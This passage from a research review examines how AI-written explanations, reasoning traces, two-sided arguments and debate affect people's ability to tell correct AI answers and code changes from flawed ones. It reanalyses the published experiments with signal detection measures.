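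Skipping a check can be sensible. If only one change in a hundred had a fault, a check would save an average of 1.8 minutes, so skipping a 12-minute check would be a good decision even if a fault got through. Fok and Weld similarly distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. The overreliance rates in these experiments are based on outcomes.

### Explanations written by language models

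A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how such explanations change people's estimates of whether the model is right, which is close to measuring $p$. The 301 participants saw answers that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gave to exam questions, or that GPT-4o gave to trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

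The researchers measured discrimination with AUC, which here is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' own probabilities for their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

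In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words and gave no reasons ("I am sure that the answer is [A]"). People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the version without reasons, with moderate statistical evidence that there was no difference.

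Wording that matched the model's own confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its internal probability was low, did make people's estimates more accurate. The researchers estimated this effect by selecting the cases where the wording happened to match. People's own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to find the right answer even when they suspected that the model was wrong.

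In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts such as "Explain step by step". They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions that had two possible answers, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta, and the discrimination and acceptance bias that these rates imply.

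| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Acceptance bias, $c$ | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

(Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones.)

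Explanations mostly made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful aid should. Explanations also reduced interest in follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one if it gave no explanation or sources, compared with 27.6% if it gave an explanation. Kim and colleagues note that a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues also found that explanations increased overreliance.

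Sources can make checking take less effort, but only for people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may account for only part of this gap.

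Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three questions had such explanations, and the researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the result fits the verification argument, because a reader can use those two numbers to check the claim without looking anything up.

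Everyday chatbot answers may offer less to check than the answers in this experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 31.9% of these, the chatbot's answer appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved conversations may lack some sources that users could see at the time. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges, but the data don't show how often they checked elsewhere.

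Unlike people answering trivia questions, programmers can check AI advice by running the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from researchers who had used AI for a programming task. Just over half mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task without it.

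## Judging answers to hard exam questions

Someone who asks an AI a hard physics question has no code to run, and may be able to judge the answer only by what the AI writes about it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately put people in that position in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They reasoned that people who could work out the answer alone could ignore the explanation, so testing them would reveal little about its effect.

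### Five ways to present an answer

The questions came from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an argument about a question, but usually not enough to solve it. Each person saw eight questions with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four questions were the same for everybody, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Each correct judgement earned 25 cents on top of a $3 base payment.

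There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different:

- **Answer only:** the question and the AI's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the answer and the full text that the model, DeepSeek R1, had produced before giving it.
- **Reasoning summary:** the answer and a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini. Many commercial products show something similar.
- **One-sided explanation:** the answer and up to 250 words on why it was correct, written by another model, DeepSeek V3.
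- **Two-sided explanation:** the answer, up to 250 words on why it might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not, also by DeepSeek V3.

DeepSeek V3 was given the question and DeepSeek R1's answer, but not R1's reasoning trace. For the one-sided explanation, it was told to defend the answer even when the answer was wrong. The explanation could therefore only match how R1 had reached its answer by luck.

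The table shows how often people accepted the AI's answers. The last two columns are recalculated from the pooled rates using the signal detection formulas given earlier, treating each group as a single reviewer.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Discrimination, $d'$ | Acceptance bias, $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
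| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

"False trust" is the researchers' own measure. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}} = \frac{wF}{wF + (1-w)H}$$

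Here $H$ and $F$ are, as before, the shares of correct and wrong answers that people accept, and $w$ is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, which was one half in this experiment. False trust is calculated from people's decisions, not their attitudes. It also differs from overreliance. The trace left overreliance unchanged at 54% of the wrong answers but lowered false trust because people accepted more correct answers.

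False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the trace group did, false trust would be about 7% instead of 41.9%, even though people would be no better at spotting mistakes.

### Did the trace only persuade?

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their introduction adds that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. Their own figures contradict this, since false trust was highest in the answer-only group and lower in all four of the others. (In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure for the answer-only group and put it down to the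 participants' limited knowledge.)

The acceptance rates don't fit the conclusion about traces either. If traces had merely persuaded people, discrimination would have stayed at the answer-only level of 0.16. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0%, so acceptance of wrong answers should have risen to about 70%, but it stayed at 54%. People who saw the trace became more lenient overall, but they also seem to have learned something from it, and their discrimination was about the same as that of people who saw the two-sided explanation.

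"Persuasive" better describes the one-sided explanation. It was the only format with which people accepted more wrong answers than they did with the answer alone, but their acceptance of correct answers rose by much more.

People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided explanation, and their acceptance bias was almost the same as with the answer alone. But each rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. (The standard error measures how far a figure would typically move by chance if someone repeated the experiment.) The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, or about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The trace's gain on correct answers was about 2.2 standard errors, but its gain in $d'$ was only about 1.6 because $d'$ combines the uncertainty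 of two rates. These calculations treat the judgements as independent, but each person made eight of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The experiment is therefore too small to show that any of the formats helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or to show whether the trace or the two-sided explanation worked better. It gives little reason to think that traces make people more likely to accept answers without helping them judge whether those answers are correct.

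Participants also had little money at stake. An accuracy of 60.4%, the best in the experiment, earned about 21 cents more than flipping a coin would have. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when they had more money to lose, so participants here might have read the longer texts more closely if they had been paid more for accuracy.

### Familiar questions and helpful explanations

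Before seeing the AI's answer to a question, participants said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve the question with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answers correctly.

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
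| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation. But few people said so, and judging by the percentages, the two-sided figure for this group appears to come from only 13 judgements. Among those who might have solved the question with more time, the two-sided explanation gave the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (35.7%). Among those who couldn't solve it, the trace did slightly better on both measures.

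A developer reviewing an agent's code is usually able to write the change but unwilling to spend the time, which matches the middle column. There, every kind of explanation did better than the answer alone, though the reasoning summary helped least.

After each judgement, participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces, which were DeepSeek R1's own reasoning. Another model had written the one-sided explanations without seeing that reasoning.

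Based on counts calculated from the published percentages, people called the one-sided explanation helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones, so their ratings barely depended on whether the AI was right. They called the trace helpful for 62 of the right answers and 51 of the wrong ones.

When people rated a trace helpful, they accepted most answers, whether right (55 of 62) or wrong (43 of 51). When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and only 11 of 49 wrong ones. Most of the trace group's ability to tell right from wrong therefore came from the traces people rated unhelpful. Perhaps a rambling or confused trace was a sign that the model was having difficulty with the question. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have called some traces unhelpful because they had just rejected the answer.

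If confusion in the trace was the useful sign, a tidy summary could remove it. Discrimination was lower with the summary than with the trace, which fits this idea, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This matters for products such as Claude Code, which let users read a summary of the reasoning in place of the original.

The pattern was reversed for the two-sided explanation. People who found it helpful accepted 53 of 73 right answers and 30 of 66 wrong ones, while those who didn't find it helpful did about as well as guessing.

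### The case against an answer

DeepSeek R1 correctly evaluated an integral in one of the questions. The case against its answer in the two-sided explanation was that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong. DeepSeek R1 had made none of these mistakes. Someone could raise such objections to any answer, so they can make readers more cautious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

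An objection is more useful if it names something the reader can check. In the billing example, "time-zone conversions can fail in edge cases" applies to any program that converts times, but the developer can find out in a minute whether "this puts a sale at 12:30 a.m. on 1 July in June" is true.

An earlier experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found a drawback to two-sided explanations. Eighty crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Some read a ChatGPT explanation that gave a verdict, which was right 78% of the time. Others read a case for the claim and a case against it, with no overall verdict. On claims where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, accuracy was 35% for workers who read that explanation and 56% for those who read both sides. Where the verdict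 was right, the figures were 87% and 73%.

By these figures, showing both sides gains 21 points when the AI is wrong and loses 14 when it is right. If missing an error and doubting a correct answer are equally harmful, showing both sides helps overall only when the AI is wrong more than 40% of the time. (Comparing the one-sided and two-sided groups in the exam experiment gives a similar threshold, about 36%.) If the AI is wrong one time in ten, missing an error would have to do about six times as much harm as doubting a correct answer for showing both sides to be worthwhile. That may well be true of a payment system, but probably not of a throwaway script.

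The participants' comments help explain the loss. People mostly went by which side sounded stronger, and ChatGPT could write a good argument for a false claim by making up a fact. In about a quarter of cases, both sides supported the same verdict because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given. These failures helped people, but a more capable model would probably fail this way less often.

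People who read the relevant Wikipedia passages were correct 79% of the time when the ordinary explanation was right and 54% of the time when it was wrong, which was about as good as people who saw both sides. They took two and a half minutes per claim, while people reading the ordinary explanation took one minute.

Letting the two sides answer each other may work better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each. They arranged for about half the human judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

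The improvement within the debate group is fairly convincing. The advantage over a single adviser is less certain, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores also differ by only slightly more than one standard error, based on group sizes of about 90 and 80 people inferred from the percentages.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports better results with debate than with a single adviser, this time on claims about COVID-19. Among judges sceptical of the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with one adviser, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

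### Missing steps and confident wording

In another experiment, with 800 American crowd workers, researchers planted the flaws in the reasoning instead of leaving them uncontrolled, as in the exam experiment. Each person saw a picture of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. The reasoning was either sound or had one flaw, which could be a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied whether the wording was hedged, neutral or confident. Participants said whether they noticed an error in the reasoning, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the response.

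| Share of people who reported an error | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

("Right" here means that the verdict matched the majority view of the people who had labelled the pictures.)

Missing steps were the hardest flaws to notice, presumably because readers had no faulty text to spot. They were also the most common flaw the researchers found in the reasoning of six real models. The billing bug is a flaw of this kind, because the agent's trace leaves out summer time.

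People reported more of the real errors when the verdict was wrong, but they also reported many more errors in sound reasoning. The signal detection formulas applied to these rates give a $d'$ for missing steps of about 1.3 when the verdict was right and 0.6 when it was wrong. Disagreeing with the verdict seems to have made people more suspicious of the reasoning overall, but no better at finding what was wrong. The opposite case is more worrying for code review, because a developer who sees passing tests already has a reason to agree with the result and may not check the steps carefully.

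Confident wording lowered the share of flaws people noticed to 40.5%, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Their trust ratings were the same for confident and neutral wording, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the effect. Confident wording may have made people worse at spotting flaws or just more reluctant to object, and distinguishing the two would also require comparing how often they objected to sound reasoning in each tone.

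Reasoning can also draw attention away from something the reader knows and the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions with an AI's help. For the first 20 candidates, participants worked from ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, they also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality suited the job. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

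In this later stage, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% if they saw extensive reasoning. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2, 16.2 and 15.0 percentage points respectively. These differences are modest, but they appeared even though people had made their own choice before seeing the AI's, and shortening the reasoning didn't reliably prevent them.

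Developers are often in the same position. They may know that the shop closes its books at 2 a.m., or that a customer depends on an odd feature of the old report. The agent won't mention these facts in its account of its work if nobody has told it about them, and a fluent account may make developers more likely to forget them.

### When the reader can check

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations clearly failed in one case and clearly succeeded in another. In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When an explanation was added, their accuracy was about the same (48.8%), but they were more confident.

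In another study, 80 people answered LSAT logic questions with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When people saw only the AI's answer, they answered correctly on 62.5% of the questions the AI got right and 27.5% of those it got wrong. When the AI also explained its answer, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall, people's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, which was higher than the AI's own 60%.

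Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit on LSAT questions. When Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written explanations from that work, participants were right only 55.5% of the time. The newer explanations came from ChatGPT-5 and may have been clearer. The difference between puzzles and logic questions also fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check. Each LSAT group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

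Checking code is more like checking answers to the logic questions than to the physics ones, because a developer can compare an explanation with the diff and then run the program. But the experiment's numbers would be different for coding agents. Half the exam answers had to be wrong for the experiment to measure anything, and an agent that got half its changes wrong would soon lose its users. A change can also be mostly right, and a developer can repair it instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

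The ability to run code helps less with silent defects. In the billing example, all the tests pass and the explanation sounds reasonable. So until the developer thinks to try a summer date, they are judging the fix by how convincing the explanation is, much as the participants judged the physics answers.

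## Judging code changes with more or less explanation

A developer who reviews a code change can at least read the code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave people real code changes and varied how much an AI reviewer explained its verdict on each.

The changes were nine pull requests from a public collection of textbook algorithms in Python, such as bubble sort and converting decimal numbers to binary. Each changed fewer than 55 lines and made sense without the rest of the project. The project had merged four and rejected five. The researchers recruited 34 people through a website for paid studies. All knew some Python, about half worked as developers, and eight were students. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, recommended accepting or rejecting each change, and the participants then made their own decision and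 wrote down why.

Each person judged three pull requests (one easy, one medium and one hard) in each of three versions:

- **Verdict only:** the word "accept" or "reject" below the diff.
- **Comments:** the verdict and a list of five to ten review comments beside the diff, averaging 320 words in total.
- **Line explanations:** the verdict, the comments and highlighted pieces of code in the diff. Hovering over a highlight opened an explanation of how that code had led to a comment and how the comment affected the verdict. These explanations averaged another 473 words.

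| | Verdict only | Comments | Line explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreement with the AI | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Average time per change | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Three versions make three pairs to compare, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that a chance difference will look like a real one. Gao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison when there are several. Only two differences were significant after the correction. Compared with people who saw the verdict alone, people trusted the AI more when they saw line explanations and agreed with it more often when they saw comments. The differences in time were not significant even before the correction.

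### Why trust and agreement came apart

People gave the highest trust ratings to the version with line explanations, but followed the AI most often in the version with comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that trust keeps rising with detail, but agreement peaks at a moderate level because readers scrutinize detailed explanations more. In their account, comments give just enough justification to make a verdict seem reasonable. Line explanations make the AI look more credible, but they also expose more reasoning for readers to object to.

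The participants' written reasons only weakly support this idea. Every reason expressing disagreement with the AI's rationale or uncertainty about it came from the version with line explanations. But people overruled the AI 23 times in that version, and their reasons included only 11 coded references to the AI, counting those that agreed with it. Most people wrote about the code instead.

The timing doesn't support the scrutiny hypothesis either. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the comments and line explanations together would take more than three minutes to read. People spent less than three minutes on the whole task, including reading the diff and writing a reason, so most of them can't have read everything. The comments alone would take about 80 seconds, yet people with comments finished slightly sooner than people who had only a verdict. They must have skimmed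 the comments or spent less time on the code.

It is also possible that comments and line explanations do not differ in their effects on trust or agreement, since neither gap remained statistically significant after the correction. The two differences that did remain significant are compatible with a simpler account, in which any explanation raises both trust and agreement.

Trust ratings for the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time" differed significantly between the three versions, even though the AI's verdicts were right every time in all three.

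### An AI reviewer that was never wrong

The AI's verdict counted as right if it matched what the project had done with the pull request. Gao and colleagues deliberately kept every verdict correct so that only the explanations would vary. Participants' accuracy was therefore just their rate of agreement with the AI, and someone who copied every verdict without looking at the code would have scored 100%.

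The experiment measured how often people follow correct verdicts ($H$) but not how often they follow wrong ones ($F$), so nobody can calculate how well they tell the two apart. In signal detection terms, the rise in agreement from 66.7% to 89.2% is a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose that people given only a verdict would follow half of the wrong ones. If comments merely persuade, the same shift would raise that to 79%. If comments help people recognise bad advice, the figure would fall below half. The results fit both possibilities equally well.

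Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra disagreement with line explanations may reflect better-calibrated trust. That could be true of an AI that is sometimes wrong, but this experiment counted every disagreement as an error. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought its verdict contradicted it, and so accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting. The participant appears to have scrutinized the AI's reasoning carefully, but the study counted the decision as wrong.

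Meeting that standard is also different from finding bugs, because a project can reject a change for other reasons, such as poor style or an existing version of the same function. Many of the AI's comments were about documentation, naming and formatting, and 55% of the reasons participants gave were about how easy the code would be to maintain. The faulty line in the billing example could be easy to read and still be wrong.

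The program that randomly assigned pull requests to versions shuffled them incorrectly, so some pairings came up more often than others. Each person still saw one easy, one medium and one hard change in each version, but one version may have received more than its share of changes that were easy to judge. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might write shorter or more pointed comments.

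Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up that would cross the three levels of explanation with correct and flawed verdicts, for six combinations. Testing both kinds of verdict would supply the missing half of the measurement, so researchers could tell whether explanations help developers distinguish correct verdicts from flawed ones or just make them more willing to accept any verdict.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one by Gao and colleagues, which had 102 judgements per version altogether. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in how often people follow flawed verdicts, researchers would need nearly 400 judgements of flawed verdicts in each version. Making half the verdicts flawed would keep the total under 800 judgements per version, but participants might soon learn to distrust the AI. With one flawed verdict in five, each version would need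 almost 2,000 judgements.

For coding agents, the follow-up should also separate flawed verdicts that recommend accepting a bad change from those that recommend rejecting a good one. An agent that explains its own work is nearly always arguing for acceptance, but five of the nine verdicts in this experiment were rejections. Explanations might help people resist a mistaken rejection without helping them resist a mistaken acceptance.

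### Flawed analyses with the code hidden

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied nearly the opposite situation, in which the AI's work was always flawed and the reader had only the explanation. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional programming or data science experience. Each assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical television company. A Llama 3.1 model had written and run the code for each analysis, then described its methods and results in ordinary language.

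The researchers took several steps to make participants suspicious of the AI. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay.

The flaws Virk and Liu studied came from the model itself. They had the model produce its analyses, corrected its descriptions of the code where they were inaccurate or incomplete, and then identified what was wrong with each approach. Every analysis had at least one flaw, and some flaws were serious enough to cause a bad business decision. The table gives four examples.

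| What the AI had to do | What was wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gain from choosing the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tested only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | Fewer than half |
| Find the settings that maximise sales | It never looked beyond past levels of spending | Nobody |
| Add variables that help predict sales | It left out useful ones, such as the delayed effect of marketing | Nobody |

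Participants didn't catch any flaw consistently, and many were caught by only one person. A lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain this, because a marketing professional knows about holidays and about raising an advertising budget. Participants often commented on the general method instead of checking its steps. They were also better at spotting errors in the text than at noticing omissions. Missing steps were also the hardest flaws to see in the experiment on moral reasoning.

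Some participants wanted charts or forecasts that they could compare with their own experience. One chief marketing officer, shown an accuracy score of about 134 million and no illustration, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". The complaint was reasonable, because the explanation gave the officer nothing to check.

In a second survey with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu broke each explanation into numbered steps. For half of the tasks, they also listed two alternatives to each of the AI's choices. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested a single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives, perhaps because the technical alternatives distracted them from a simple mistake. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Most of these weren't the flaws that the alternatives pointed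 to, so the alternatives may have made people think harder in general. The comparison is weak evidence because only nine people saw each version of a task, and the analyses were newly generated and differed from those in the first survey.

Neither Gao and colleagues' experiment nor Virk and Liu's can show whether people were able to tell good work from bad. Gao and colleagues' participants could score perfectly by agreeing with everything. Every analysis in Virk and Liu's experiment had flaws, so participants could do well by complaining about everything. Some of their complaints were mistaken, such as an objection that the AI should have used more data to test a model than to build it. Virk and Liu also had no group without an explanation, so their results don't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

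Their participants also had fewer ways to check than a developer has. A developer who doubts an agent's account of the date fix can open the diff or try a sale in July, while these participants could only reread the text. Still, the flaws in the table were all in the approach, so an accurate description would make them visible. People did not reliably find them even with warnings, money and a faithful explanation.

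### Correct and incorrect assertions

A newer experiment varied both the explanation and the correctness of the work, though on code smaller than a pull request. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks a program's result and raises an error if the check fails. Participants saw a short function, a description of what it should do and an AI-written assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

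The researchers prepared a correct and an incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions. Each assertion appeared with no comment or with one of four kinds of comment. One kind described exactly what the assertion checked. The other three added a condition that the assertion didn't contain, left out one that it did contain, or did both.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.6 and a $c$ of about −0.3, so participants could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned towards accepting both. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

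One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion didn't remove duplicates, so it would reject a correct result whenever a shared element appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of participants caught this error, which, like the missing hour in the billing example, shows up only with certain inputs.

Kaufman and colleagues predicted that comments would help. On average, they didn't, and even exact comments gave no significant improvement over none. Participants took longer when they had an exact comment (about 115 seconds, compared with 94 without a comment), but the extra time didn't make them more accurate. An exact comment on an incorrect assertion accurately describes what the line does, but the reader still has to work out whether the line should do that.

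Participants were least accurate when comments left something out. They were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% with no comment, though that gap may be due to chance. Their accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments, and their confidence was significantly higher than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). For the date fix, "subtracts five hours from the stored time" would be an exact comment, while "converts the time to New York time before reading the month" would leave out the fixed five hours.

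The experiment offers less support for the idea that comments simply make people lenient. If they did, comments would have raised accuracy on correct assertions and lowered it on incorrect ones, and Kaufman and colleagues found no such pattern. But they had only about 720 judgements across ten combinations, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The result for incomplete comments is also fairly weak evidence ($p = 0.037$, with no correction for multiple comparisons). The assertions and comments came from older models, mainly GPT-3.5, and concerned single functions. A pull request has more places where a developer could miss a fault, and its explanation can omit more.

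In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers an AI's solution to a JavaScript problem, with or without AI-written comments, and measured how closely the programmers' final code resembled the AI's. Comments significantly affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, regardless of their expertise. However, copying more of a solution is a form of agreement, and doesn't show whether people would have noticed a fault in it.

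### Where a reviewer looks

An explanation can also change which parts of the code a reviewer examines. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in small programs and had 29 developers review them. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT, and some from a review that named every planted problem. Developers who had an AI review mostly looked at the code it mentioned. Compared with working alone, starting from ChatGPT's review increased the number of minor problems developers reported, but not the number of serious ones. Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT had listed. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to check each point against the code. A coding agent's closing summary could similarly steer attention towards the parts of the change it mentions.

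Explanations attached to security warnings have similar limits. The warnings come from a static analyser, a program that scans code for patterns associated with security weaknesses, and many are false alarms. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, first compared explanations by GPT-4 with an ordinary tool's warnings. Thirteen of 20 participants preferred the AI's explanations, but participants were no better at telling real problems from false alarms with them than with the tool's warnings. GPT-4 sometimes described a false alarm as a real problem, apparently because it was prompted to explain the weakness whether or not there was one.

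The researchers then built an agent that had to read the relevant code and the analyser's rule before explaining a warning. In a test with 24 participants, people judged 53% of the warnings correctly with the new explanations and 46% with the old ones. Neither this difference nor the change in their trust was significant. Participants proposed a correct fix for 41% of the real problems, up from 19%, but this increase fell just short of significance. In interviews, they said that they based their trust on their own reading of the code, and that they valued the links because they led quickly to the right place. Both versions included explanations, so the experiment measured the effect of improving an explanation rather than adding one.

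Reviewers may intend to do this checking themselves. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 55.2% said that working through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written pull request, compared with 28.5% for one written by a person. But in an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in the same paper, labelling code as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect on 385 developers. More complex code did lead them to accept more incorrect changes.

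Kaufman and colleagues also watched ten programmers think aloud, and their behaviour suggests why good intentions may not be enough. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer judged an assertion wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a mistake and used the example to confirm it. A developer who reads a reassuring account of the date fix has no such suspicion, so they have little reason to try a sale in July.

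## Understanding code that an agent wrote

Developers usually come to understand code by writing it. A developer who works with a coding agent misses that step but still keeps the code, unlike a person reviewing a small change in an experiment, who can forget about it afterwards.

### A small game, built two ways

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested how well 54 computer science students understood a program they had just built with AI help. The students had up to 50 minutes to make a web page for "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe played on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn, and a full row or column wins but a diagonal doesn't. The page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was or who had won.

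Half the students used an agent that edited their files directly. After each run, they saw a summary of at most two sentences and a diff of the edits, which they could accept or reject. The other half used a chatbot that ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, but had no access to their code. It gave only brief advice and generic snippets of a few lines, so these students had to write the game themselves.

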